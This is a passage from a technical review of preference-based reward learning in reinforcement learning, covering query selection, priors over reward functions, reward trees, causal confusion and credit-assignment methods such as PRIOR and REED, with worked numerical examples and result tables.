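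Clips from the last round are promising but similar, and clips from earlier rounds are more varied. MoP-RL saves clips from every round because a person comparing near-copies from the last round might give unreliable answers. The pool therefore includes behaviour that the current reward model scores highly and behaviour that it scores poorly, and an unexpected label can reveal an error in either score. MoP-RL then picks pairs from this pool by information gain.

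In a simple maze with 60 queries, MoP-RL reached 100 per cent success after 30 training episodes, while PEBBLE needed 200. Those counts exclude the 1,000 episodes MoP-RL used to learn to predict the next state and the 150 PEBBLE used for exploration. If both methods can reuse this early data for new reward functions, MoP-RL needs less total experience only when there are six or more reward functions. In a version of the maze where the agent sees only images, MoP-RL succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts with 1,000 queries and PEBBLE never did, although PEBBLE used more experience in total. These tests compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the varied queries contributed.

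UBP2, the planning method introduced earlier, carries out its plans before asking for comparisons. Nabail and colleagues give its planner separate bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the environment's dynamics and the long-run value. The learner then searches the whole replay buffer for pairs with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. The table shows success averaged over ten Meta-world tasks and over the course of training, so faster learning also raises the average.

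| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without the bonus for uncertain rewards | 75.5% |
| Without the bonus for uncertain values | 74.3% |
| Without the bonus for uncertain dynamics | 69.8% |
| Without its query rule | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |
| RUNE | 60.8% |

Removing UBP2's bonus for uncertain rewards hardly changed the result, while removing its bonus for uncertain dynamics lowered the result by 6 points. Exploration therefore seems to have helped UBP2 mainly to learn how the environment works, and less to find behaviour for the teacher to judge. Although UBP2 explores widely, its query rule favours pairs with high predicted reward, and this rule mattered about as much as the dynamics bonus.

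Nabail and colleagues also prove that UBP2's average regret per episode shrinks towards zero as episodes accumulate, if the errors in its value estimates grow slowly enough. The proof assumes well-calibrated Gaussian processes (statistical models that give an uncertainty for every prediction) and a perfect planner. The experiments used neural-network ensembles, so the guarantee does not directly cover them.

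### When a recent pool should win

Recent behaviour should be the better source of queries when the agent can improve in small steps and the teacher can judge those steps reliably. A walking robot's latest clips include slightly better and slightly worse strides, so each label can guide the next improvement. The locomotion results are consistent with this.

A broader pool should help when the agent has yet to discover what success looks like. If a robot arm has never touched a drawer handle, its recent clips all show failures, and ranking them may not reveal that the goal is to open the drawer. QPA's small gains on the robot-arm tasks, and the larger pools it used there, are consistent with this. But a broader pool only helps if it adds useful behaviour. Adding clips of early falls may not help an agent that already walks well.

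Errors on close pairs are another reason to prefer variety. The teacher in the PB² experiments answered at random when two returns differed by less than a chosen fraction of the larger one. Without such errors, PB² and QPA performed about equally well on the locomotion tasks. When the fraction was 10 per cent, PB² reached a return of about 750 on Walker-walk, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. Many of QPA's labels were probably random because the clips it compared were similar.

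The choice of queries also depends on what the reward model is for. If it only has to guide the current agent, accuracy near that agent's behaviour may be enough. Hu and colleagues accept that QPA's learned reward may differ from the true one. In their navigation task, the learned reward penalised detours more strictly than the true reward, which helped the agent. But a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward would pass through states that the last few trajectories never reached, as happened with the AIRL reward in PointMaze. If the reward will be reused this way, queries from the whole course of training should be safer, though none of these experiments tests this.

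### Fixed datasets and exploration before the first query

In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so the learner cannot improve the pool. It can still look for the pairs that matter most for finding a good policy. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that selecting by reward-model disagreement can waste queries on states that the best policy would never visit. Their method trains several reward models, trains a value function *V* on each, and picks the two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that maximise

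$$\left|\left(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\right) - \left(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\right)\right|$$

for two of the value functions, *i* and *j*. Suppose the first value function gives τ₁ a value of 10 and τ₂ a value of 4, while the second gives them 6 and 8. The score is |4 − (−4)| = 8, and the answer would show which value function ranks the trajectories correctly. If the second function gave 6 and 0 instead, the score would be 0. The two functions would disagree about each trajectory's value but agree that τ₁ is better by 6.

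QPA directs its queries to the current policy's behaviour, whereas OPRIDE directs them to differences that could change which policy is best. OPRIDE requires more computation because it updates the reward and value functions after every query. It also uses a smaller discount factor at steps where the value functions disagree most, so the policy relies less on uncertain long-run rewards. Yang and colleagues report strong results on Meta-world tasks with as few as ten queries. But no selection rule can make up for behaviour missing from the dataset. If it contains no successful trajectories, the teacher may never see what the agent should do.

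A learner that can still act in the environment could gather varied data first and ask for all its comparisons afterwards. Zhan and colleagues study this approach in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The learner explores deliberately before it asks, so it doesn't repeat the mistake of the early Pong queries, which covered only what an untrained agent happened to do.

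When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and height, a comparison gives information about the weight on speed only if the two clips differ in speed. The learner can check without any labels whether its clips differ in every feature, and in every combination of features that matters. If they do, later comparisons can determine the weights well enough to evaluate policies the agent has never tried. A neural reward model has no short list of features, so it is much harder to know when the data are varied enough.

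### How long the clips should be and when to ask

Longer segments let each label cover more behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips of one to two seconds nearly as fast as single states, and that the clip comparisons were much more helpful. PEBBLE likewise learned more from longer segments than from single steps.

Small differences add up over longer clips, which makes the better clip easier for a noisy teacher to identify. If one clip earns 0.2 more reward at every step, a teacher with β = 1 picks the better single step only 55 per cent of the time, but the better 25-step clip more than 99 per cent of the time. This cannot explain PEBBLE's result, because its teacher made no errors. A more likely reason is that a pair of 50-step clips covers 100 states and actions, compared with two for a pair of single steps. However, a label on a long clip does not show which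 steps made it better. Neither finding identifies a best length, which probably depends on how quickly a task's important events happen.

The timing of queries matters most when they are drawn from recent behaviour. On some difficult tasks, including Quadruped-walk and Quadruped-run, QPA at first learned faster than SAC with the true reward, then stopped improving once the queries ended. When Hu and colleagues provided more labels and spread them over the whole of training, QPA often learned faster than SAC, and on Quadruped-run it also finished with a higher return. This may be because a reward model fitted to recent behaviour becomes outdated as the policy changes, as it did in Pong. These runs had more labels as well as later ones, so they don't isolate the effect of timing. Keeping the number of labels fixed and varying when they are collected would test it directly.

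## What does the learner assume about the reward before any answer arrives?

Two learners can receive the same labels and recover different rewards. Some ambiguity remains even with unlimited labels, and a realistic query budget leaves much more. The result therefore also depends on the prior, which is whatever makes some reward functions more likely than others before the teacher answers. Bayes' rule combines the two. For a reward *r* and labels *D*,

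$$\log P(r \mid D) = \log P(D \mid r) + \log P(r) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, and the second is the prior. Many deep learners minimise the loss alone, but they still have a prior, because their inputs, network and starting weights make some rewards easier to reach than others.

### One label, two rewards

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, speed and height, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Of two segments, the teacher prefers the one whose total speed is 1 higher and whose total height is 0.9 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the probability of this preference depends only on *w*₁ + 0.9*w*₂, so the weights (1, 0), (0, 1.11) and (10, −10) fit it equally well.

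A Gaussian prior penalises the sum of the squared weights. Spreading the weight over both features gives the smallest penalty for a given fit, so the most probable reward has weights in the ratio 1 to 0.9. A Laplace prior penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which favours sparse rewards (those with few non-zero weights). A unit of weight incurs the same penalty on either feature but improves the fit more on speed, so the most probable reward puts all the weight on speed.

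If the Gaussian prior has variance 1 and the Laplace prior has scale 3, the two rewards give the label probabilities of 0.65 and 0.67. To separate them, the learner needs a query whose segments they rank differently, such as one where the first segment has 1 more speed and 2 less height, a difference of (1, −2). A difference of (1, −1) would not separate them, because both rewards rank the first segment higher. The table shows the most probable weights on speed and height before and after the answer.

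| Labels so far | Gaussian prior | Laplace prior |
|---|---|---|
| The original label | (0.35, 0.31) | (0.69, 0) |
| Teacher then prefers the faster segment | (0.65, −0.19) | (1.61, 0) |
| Teacher then prefers the higher segment | (0.11, 0.71) | (0, 1.35) |

After the second answer, both learners rank the same feature as more important, although their weights still differ. A narrower Laplace prior, with a scale below 2, would have outweighed the original label and left both weights at zero.

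A prior's effect depends on the units of the features, so giving both features the same prior does not make the learner neutral between them. If height is measured in a unit ten times smaller, the difference of 0.9 becomes 9. The Gaussian prior then gives height nine times the weight of speed, and the Laplace prior puts all the weight on height instead of speed.

### Priors stated as distributions

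*B-Pref* and PEBBLE model the reward with neural networks, but much of the earlier work in robotics used weighted sums like the one above. The designer supplies the features and the robot infers only their weights, which *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) calls a "structural bias". Errorless comparisons do not determine the reward's scale, so the learner also limits the size of the weights, for example with a uniform prior over the unit ball, the set of all weight vectors of length at most 1.

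How the learner measures length then matters in the same way as the choice between Gaussian and Laplace. The original label favours (0.74, 0.67) if the squared weights must add up to 1, and (1, 0) if the absolute weights must. The limit on length also caps the probability the model can give a label. With β = 1, no weights in the unit ball give the original label a probability above 0.79, so a learner with a more reliable teacher has to assume a larger β.

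The designer's features may also miss what the teacher cares about. In a driving task, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, added a feature computed by a neural network trained on the same comparisons. The reward with this added feature predicted preferences better than the hand-coded features alone.

A Gaussian process puts the prior on the reward function itself. The designer chooses a kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′), which gives the covariance between the rewards at two points before any labels arrive. A common choice is

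$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

With a length scale ℓ of 1, rewards at points 1 unit apart have a correlation of 0.61, while rewards at points 3 units apart have a correlation of only 0.01. A label therefore changes the predicted reward of similar behaviour and hardly affects anything else. With a longer length scale, the label affects predictions further away. A linear reward with a Gaussian prior on its weights is the special case in which the kernel is the dot product of *x* and *x*′, and there a label can change predictions arbitrarily far away.

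Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared linear and Gaussian-process priors within one algorithm. For each query, the learner draws two samples from its beliefs about the reward and the environment, computes the best policy for each sample, runs both policies and asks which result is better. Its linear version gives every state-action pair a separate weight. If *x* is the difference in visit counts between two trajectories and *y* is ½ or −½ depending on the answer, the estimated rewards are

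$$\hat r = \left(\lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}\right)^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i$$

where λ sets the strength of a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Suppose that the preferred trajectory takes step A two more times than the other and step B two fewer times. With λ = 1, the first label gives A a reward of 0.11 and B a reward of −0.11. All other steps stay at zero, however similar they are to A, because this prior does not share information between states.

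The three test problems had between 12 and about 300 state-action pairs, and a simulated teacher answered with various levels of noise. Over 100 runs per condition, the linear version and two Gaussian-process versions all did well, and the Gaussian processes were often best. The small differences suggest that the prior matters little when a learner can try every action many times. Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the linear version's policies converge to the best one. The proof requires that the learner stay uncertain about steps it has rarely taken, so that it eventually samples a high reward for them and tries them. It also assumes that the teacher's choice probabilities rise linearly with the difference in reward, unlike in the Bradley–Terry model.

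### Bayesian inference over pretrained features

For Atari games, nobody can list the relevant features of an image, and there are too many images to give each its own weight. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) took a reward network already trained on comparisons, froze all but its last layer, and used the 65 inputs to that layer as features. Their prior was uniform over last-layer weights whose absolute values sum to 1. Their program repeatedly proposed a small random change to the weights and accepted or rejected it according to the probability of the labels given the weights. It drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

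The labels ranked 12 mediocre demonstrations of each game, which makes 66 pairs. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32, and an agent trained on the most probable reward averaged 420. But a policy that never released the ball and scored nothing had an average predicted return of 6,256 across the sampled rewards, compared with 21.5 for a partly trained agent whose actual game score was 44. Longer demonstrations tended to have higher scores, so a reward that added a little for every step fitted the labels, and the policy that never released the ball lasted almost 100,000 steps. Its predicted return varied widely across the samples, however. At the fifth percentile it was −135, compared with 11.6 for the partly trained agent.

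The small number of trajectories helps to explain the disagreement. Twelve trajectories differ along at most 11 directions in feature space, even if the learner uses all 66 pairs. With 65 features, the labels therefore carry no information about the weights in at least 54 directions, and the prior alone determines the weights there.

In a follow-up, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) kept the same demonstrations and labels but changed the features. They trained the network to reconstruct the image and to predict actions, next states and the time between two frames, as well as to rank demonstrations. They also made the squared weights sum to 1. The table shows the average true score of agents trained on the average reward from each version.

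| Game | Best demonstration | 2019 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 879 | 5,505 |
| Breakout | 32 | 393 | 391 |
| Enduro | 84 | 450 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 967 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,438 | 1,119 |

The new assumptions raised the Beam Rider score sixfold, lowered the scores in Seaquest and Space Invaders by more than a fifth, and hardly changed the score in Breakout. Some of these differences may come from chance in training the agents, and two assumptions changed at once, but the labels were the same.

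Brown and colleagues then added two trajectories to the Breakout data. They ranked one from the agent trained on the most probable reward above all the demonstrations, and one from the policy that did nothing below them. The predicted return of doing nothing fell from 41 to −5, while that of the partly trained agent rose from 14 to 26. The features could therefore already represent a suitable reward, but the original labels had not ruled out the bad ones.

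### Priors built into a neural reward model

A deep learner's prior depends partly on the reward model's inputs. If the model receives only states, as in the Atari work above, it cannot represent a penalty for the torque an agent applies. The prior also depends on the network's size, since a larger network can fit more complicated functions.

PEBBLE limits the reward at each step to between −1 and 1. When comparing single steps with β = 1, the model therefore cannot predict a preference with a probability above 0.88. The limit hardly restricts predictions on 50-step segments, whose summed rewards can differ by up to 100. But training on an errorless teacher's labels widens every difference, and the largest rewards reach the limit first, so the limit tends to make large and small differences look more alike than they are.

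Weight decay shrinks a network's weights during training. With a linear reward, this is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. In a network with several layers, the reward depends on products of weights, so weight decay creates a prior over reward functions that is hard to describe, though it generally favours smoother functions.

The reward network's starting weights also affect the first queries. Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the rewards of untrained networks on small grids. Standard methods draw the weights uniformly from a range, but the resulting rewards were patchy, and which squares had high values depended on the random seed. An agent trained on such a reward heads for those squares, and the first queries often contain two very similar trajectories.

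Their remedy uses the states *s* that the agent visits while exploring before the first query. The learner fits the reward model to a constant *c* on all of them, by minimising

$$\sum_{s} \lVert \hat r(s) - c \rVert$$

and then proceeds as in PEBBLE. They tested this on grids of 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares. The true reward was minus the distance to the opposite corner, and an errorless teacher answered the queries. With the usual starting weights, the agent did much better when the random initial reward happened to increase towards the goal. With *c* = 0.4, returns were higher and varied less between runs. This is a small test, though, with three runs per method on the smaller grid, which is too few to measure variation well.

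A network whose weights all start at zero also begins with a uniform reward, yet it performed poorly, probably because comparisons cannot train it. In a typical network, zero weights block the gradient to every parameter except the final constant, which cancels when two segments of equal length are compared. The poor performance is therefore not evidence against uniform rewards. Clear preferences do contradict a constant reward, because it predicts 0.5 for every query in the Bradley–Terry model. Verma and Kambhampati also argue that a reward of zero everywhere always remains a valid solution, but this holds for learning from demonstrations, not from clear preferences.

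Ensemble members start from different random weights, but they may share a bias if they have the same architecture and training data. In PreferenceEKF, Zhou and Biyik limit the prior to 200 directions around one partly trained network, so every network outside this subspace has a prior probability of zero. This restriction matters less in practice if the subspace contains networks that produce rewards similar to those of the excluded networks.

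### Reward trees

Unlike a neural network, a decision tree divides behaviour into boxes with rules such as "altitude below 50" and assumes that every step in a box has the same reward. Bewley and colleagues tested such trees in 2022 on three simulated aircraft tasks. The learner fits each tree in four stages.

1. It estimates a total return for each trajectory, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. It gives each box the average return per step of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by the time they spend there.
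3. It adds the rule that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted labels, and repeats this until no single rule helps or the tree reaches its size limit.
4. It removes rules that contribute little.

Suppose two ten-step trajectories have estimated returns of 10 and 2, or averages of 1 and 0.2 per step. If the first spends eight steps in a box and the second spends two, the box's reward is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.2)/10, or 0.84. This method is crude because it gives every step the average reward of its trajectory, but an earlier study found it more robust than several more elaborate methods.

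The table shows how much return agents lost by training on a learned reward instead of the true one, as a share of the loss from acting at random. Each figure is the median of ten runs with 1,000 error-free labels. A negative value means that agents did better with the learned reward.

| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Chase | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Land | 0.01 | 0.05 |

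The tree did worst on Follow, the only task whose true reward is linear. This makes sense, because a tree can only approximate a slope with steps. The other two rewards contain thresholds, which suit a tree better. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks are too few to establish the pattern. On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the direction of the labels more accurately than the networks, even though the agents trained with the trees performed worse.

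The advantage of a tree is that its mistakes are visible. One tree for Chase, which had 17 boxes, contained the correct altitude limit of 50. It did not capture the ideal distance of 20 to the other aircraft, since its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. It also used features that were not part of the true reward.

### Causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when a reward model rewards something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) looked for it in simulated tasks where the learner had a great many labels. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a point on the patient's arm.

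They recorded 324 trajectories of an expert agent that took random actions between 0 and 100 per cent of the time, and used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs. A network with two hidden layers learned a reward from these labels, and a new agent then trained on this learned reward for a million steps. The table compares these agents with agents trained on the true reward, averaged over three runs.

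| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels predicted correctly on new trajectories | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success, true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Predicted return of the agent trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Predicted return of the agent trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

In the last two rows, the reward model gave the worse agent the higher return, so the fault lay in the model rather than in the agent's training. This check is needed because an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), which studies the problem for fixed datasets, gives the example of CoinRun, a game where the coin is always on the right and agents may learn to run right instead of collecting it.

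In Feeding, most recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. On that side, the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position change together, so both explain the labels. The network learned to reward the signed difference, and the robot moved its spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The network could represent the distance, but its training led to a reward with a nearly constant slope.

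The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. Its inputs included joint speeds, which are irrelevant to the true reward but slightly correlated with it in the data. The model gave speed a small positive weight, much as the Gaussian prior in the two-feature example gives weight to any feature that accompanies the preferred segment. The agent could then raise its speed far beyond anything in the data. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance in Reacher but did not help in Feeding, where the true reward depends on the misleading input.

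Neither more labels nor larger networks reliably helped. Increasing the number of labels from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6 to 60 per cent in Feeding, but only from 4 to 10 per cent in Reacher, where the true return fell from −13 to −43. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller network on the training data (an EPIC distance of 0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the behaviour of the trained agent (0.71 against 0.60).

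Label noise had a similar effect. A noisy teacher with β = 1 mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of the Reacher pairs, but the agents did much worse, even though accuracy on new labels stayed high. Skipping pairs of poor trajectories also hurt performance, although it had helped PEBBLE on Quadruped. Skipping may permanently remove examples of bad behaviour from a fixed dataset, whereas PEBBLE keeps collecting new clips.

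The outcome also depends on whether the reward model's inputs include what the teacher is judging. In a separate Feeding test, Tien and colleagues removed the food from the learner's inputs. Success fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent given the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without information about the food, so only the reward model needed it. In Itch Scratching, the network had all the necessary inputs but needed to combine several of them to recognise a scratch. Adding an input that indicated a successful scratch improved performance sharply.

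Tien and colleagues selected tasks that showed the problem, so these failure rates are not typical of preference-based learning. On Half Cheetah, where the reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the model ranked the agents in roughly the right order once it had 7,140 labels.

They also tried two fixes, the first of which was to penalise the agent for leaving the training data. This made the results worse. They then collected labels during training, as Christiano and colleagues had done. In each of 50 rounds, the learner compared ten new trajectories with one another and with the old ones, then updated the reward model and the policy. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward model remained accurate.

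This seems to conflict with the Breakout result, where two extra trajectories corrected the predictions. One difference is that the Atari learner inferred its weights again from all the labels, whereas the network continued from a reward that was already wrong. The Breakout test was also easier to pass because it checked predictions only for known policies, including the two that had just supplied the new trajectories. It did not train a new agent, which might have exposed another fault.

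### How the prior chooses the first queries

Before the first label, every selection rule based on uncertainty relies on the prior alone. In dueling posterior sampling, the first two trajectories come from policies that are optimal for two random rewards. A learner with the same Gaussian prior on every weight and a noisy teacher assigns more expected information to pairs whose segments are further apart in feature space. It therefore starts by querying the pair with the largest difference it can find, whether or not that difference matters to the teacher. Changing the units of a feature can change which pair it picks.

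Each answer then reduces the uncertainty in one direction. In the two-feature example, after the label on the difference (1, 0.9), uncertainty is greatest for differences such as (0.9, −1), where the most probable reward gives both options the same score. The label provides a little less than half as much information about its own direction as the prior did, so it takes two or three such labels to outweigh the prior there. With 65 independent features of similar size, outweighing the prior in every direction takes roughly 150 labels. A deep reward model has thousands of weights, and although many of them hardly affect the reward, its prior can influence which queries are chosen for much longer.

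A prior that merely makes the true reward unlikely does limited damage if the queries are informative. Suppose the prior favours another reward over the true one by 1,000 to 1, and each answer has a probability of 0.88 under the true reward and 0.12 under the other. Each answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the true reward by about seven, so four answers are enough to make it the more likely of the two.

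If the prior gives a reward function zero probability, no answer can change that, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the labels. A learner whose only features are speed and height can therefore never discover that the teacher wants the robot to be quiet. It can still become certain about the weights on those two features, and once all the rewards it considers plausible predict the same answers, neither ensemble disagreement nor information gain will lead it to ask about noise.

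## Can knowledge from outside the comparisons improve reward recovery?

The priors in the previous section came from the learner's features, network and starting weights. A learner can also use knowledge of how the environment behaves, recordings of good or bad behaviour, labels from other tasks, or a reward function someone has already written. In experiments with simulated teachers, such knowledge has raised agents' returns or reduced the number of labels they needed. Few of these experiments measured whether the reward model also came closer to the true reward.

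### Dividing the credit within a segment

Much of this work addresses credit assignment, which means working out which steps in a segment led to its label. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on each segment's total reward, so many ways of dividing that reward among the steps fit a label equally well. Suppose a robot arm approaches a drawer, grips the handle, pulls and lets go, and the teacher prefers this four-step segment to one in which the arm does nothing. The table shows three invented reward functions that all give zero for doing nothing.

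| Division | Approach | Grip | Pull | Let go | Sum | Sum for a clip of four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| All on the pull | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All on the approach | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

With β = 1, all three rewards give the label a probability of 0.88, but an agent trained on the third would approach the handle repeatedly without opening the drawer. The learner could distinguish them by asking the teacher to compare the original clip with a clip of four approaches. The probability that the teacher prefers the original clip is 0.5 under the first reward, 0.88 under the second and 0.002 under the third. With a small query budget, the learner may never make this query.

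*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a similar failure in a small gridworld, where a robot earns reward for its first visit to each tomato plant. The simulated teacher preferred runs that visited more plants. After 1,800 labels, a reward model learned from scratch rewarded every step onto a plant's square, so the agent stayed on one plant.

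### Steps that help to predict the future

PRIOR divides credit according to how much each step helps to predict what happens later. Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, built it on PEBBLE. A transformer, a type of neural network, learns to predict a segment's final state from the states before it. In doing so it computes attention weights, which are positive, add up to 1 and control how much each earlier state contributes to the prediction. If *w*ₜ is the weight on step *t*, the learner adds the loss

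$$L_{\text{attention}} = \sum_t w_t \log\frac{w_t}{u_t}, \qquad u_t = \frac{\exp \hat r_t}{\sum_j \exp \hat r_j}$$

The loss is zero when the shares *u* equal the attention weights. Suppose the weights for the drawer clip are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The even reward then has a loss of 0.30, and reducing that loss to zero requires a reward for pulling that is ln 6, or about 1.8, higher than the reward for approaching. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the loss, so the labels can still determine which segment has the higher total.

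PRIOR's other loss prevents a segment from getting credit only because the other segment contained a failure. A classifier receives both segments and learns to predict the label. The learner then measures how strongly each step influences the prediction, sets the values for the losing segment to zero or below, and fits the rewards to the resulting values. In the main version, both networks receive short descriptions such as "at the left edge" instead of the agent's raw observations.

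The claim that PRIOR halves the feedback needed comes from experiments on an 8-by-8 grid. The true reward was negative everywhere and rose towards the goal, and a simulated teacher answered the queries without error. With 40 queries, PRIOR recovered this pattern and learned a policy that reached the goal, while PEBBLE needed 96. Verma and Metcalf described these experiments as initial.

The test partly measured the sign of the reward, which PRIOR cannot learn. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither the predicted preferences between equal-length segments nor PRIOR's two extra losses. PRIOR's negative rewards must therefore have had another cause, such as the network's starting weights. A fairer test forced both methods' rewards to lie between −1 and 0. Both agents then learned the optimal policy, so the outside knowledge did not improve behaviour, but it did bring the reward closer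 to the true one. On a correlation-based measure from Gleave and colleagues, the distance was 0.54 for PRIOR and 0.82 for the other method.

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the attention idea to simulated robots. In Hindsight PRIOR, a larger transformer trains on the replay buffer, so it needs no extra experience. The learner adds up the predicted rewards in a segment of *T* steps to get a total Ĝ, then uses the attention weights αₜ to divide that total among the steps:

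$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\right)^2$$

In the drawer example, the even reward totals 2, so the targets are 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2. These also add up to 2, so moving the rewards towards them leaves the predicted label unchanged. A reward of zero at every step satisfies the second term perfectly, which may explain why the agent learned nothing when λ was very large.

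Verma and Metcalf compared Hindsight PRIOR with PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net on six Meta-world tasks and three Control Suite tasks, with five runs each and a teacher that made no errors. Hindsight PRIOR scored 0.66 on Meta-world and 0.59 on the Control Suite, relative to SAC trained with the true reward. The other methods scored 0.53 to 0.56 and 0.48 to 0.55. The reported gains of 20 and 15 per cent match Hindsight PRIOR's lead over the average of the other four methods, and its lead over the best of them was 18 and 7 per cent. These gains measure how well the agents performed, not how closely the reward model matched the true reward, although the paper describes them as recovering more reward.

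Dividing the total evenly among the steps, without attention weights, did about as well as PEBBLE, so the gain seems to have come from the attention weights rather than the extra loss alone. Hindsight PRIOR also tolerated labelling errors. On Window Open, it did better with 20 per cent of labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

Both methods assume that the steps that help predict the future are the ones the teacher cares about. Suppose a robot carrying a tray cracks a vase. The crack doesn't affect where the robot goes next, so the transformer can give it little weight, but the teacher may choose between clips because of the crack alone. Hindsight PRIOR's attention weights are also never negative, so every step's target has the same sign as the segment's total, and a collision in an otherwise good clip gets a positive target.

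### Reward models that also predict the next state

Knowledge of the environment can also shape the reward network's internal representation without specifying how to divide the credit. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called REED. The reward network converts a state and an action into a list of numbers. A small network uses this list to predict a similar list for the next state, and a linear layer uses it to predict the reward. Only the reward prediction needs labels, so the rest can train on every transition in the replay buffer.

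Let ŷ be the predicted representation of the next state, *y* the actual one, and *y*ₖ the representations of the candidate states in a batch. Metcalf and colleagues tried two losses:

$$L_{\text{distillation}} = -\cos(\hat y, y), \qquad L_{\text{contrastive}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\hat y, y)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(\hat y, y_k)/\tau)}$$

The distillation loss is lower when the predicted representation points in the same direction as the actual one. The contrastive loss trains the network to pick the true next state out of the batch, and the constant τ controls how sharply it must distinguish the candidates. The table shows normalised returns averaged over training, for ten runs with a teacher that makes no errors.

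| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Walker, 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped, 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped, 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah, 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Button Press, 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 | 0.35 |
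| Button Press, 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Metcalf and colleagues claim that REED achieves with 50 labels what existing methods achieve with 500. Against PEBBLE, the table supports this only for Quadruped, and only with the distillation loss. On Walker and Cheetah, REED with 50 labels came close to PEBBLE with 500 but did not match it. The abstract also reports that REED reached 83 per cent on Quadruped with 50 labels, but the table lists that figure for Meta-Reward-Net and gives REED's best result as 65 per cent.

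The gain with 50 labels is still large on Walker and Cheetah. To test whether any extra training task would have helped as much, Metcalf and colleagues replaced next-state prediction with a task based on altered images. With 50 labels on Walker, this task barely improved on PEBBLE.

On Meta-world, the distillation version often failed because its representation collapsed. A network that outputs the same numbers for every state can predict perfectly and minimize the loss, but its representation contains no information. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the collapse to the similarity between observations in these tasks. The contrastive loss discourages collapse because identical representations make it impossible to pick out the true next state.

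REED assumes that actions with similar outcomes should get similar rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added the same kind of training to a preference learner in the tomato gridworld, and the agent did worse than without it. They suspect that the representation lacked information the reward depended on. For instance, a robot's first and second steps onto a plant's square look much alike, but only the first earns a reward.

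### Demonstrations, related tasks and poor behaviour

Recorded behaviour can provide information about the reward. Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari agents on human play as well as comparisons, and these agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. But if the person's clip is always automatically labelled as better than the agent's, the labels will be wrong once the agent plays better than the person.

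In their 2020 work on combining sources of feedback, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues instead turned a demonstration into a probability distribution over rewards. Their model assumes that a person is more likely to demonstrate trajectories with higher returns. For a trajectory τ and a reward with weights *w*,

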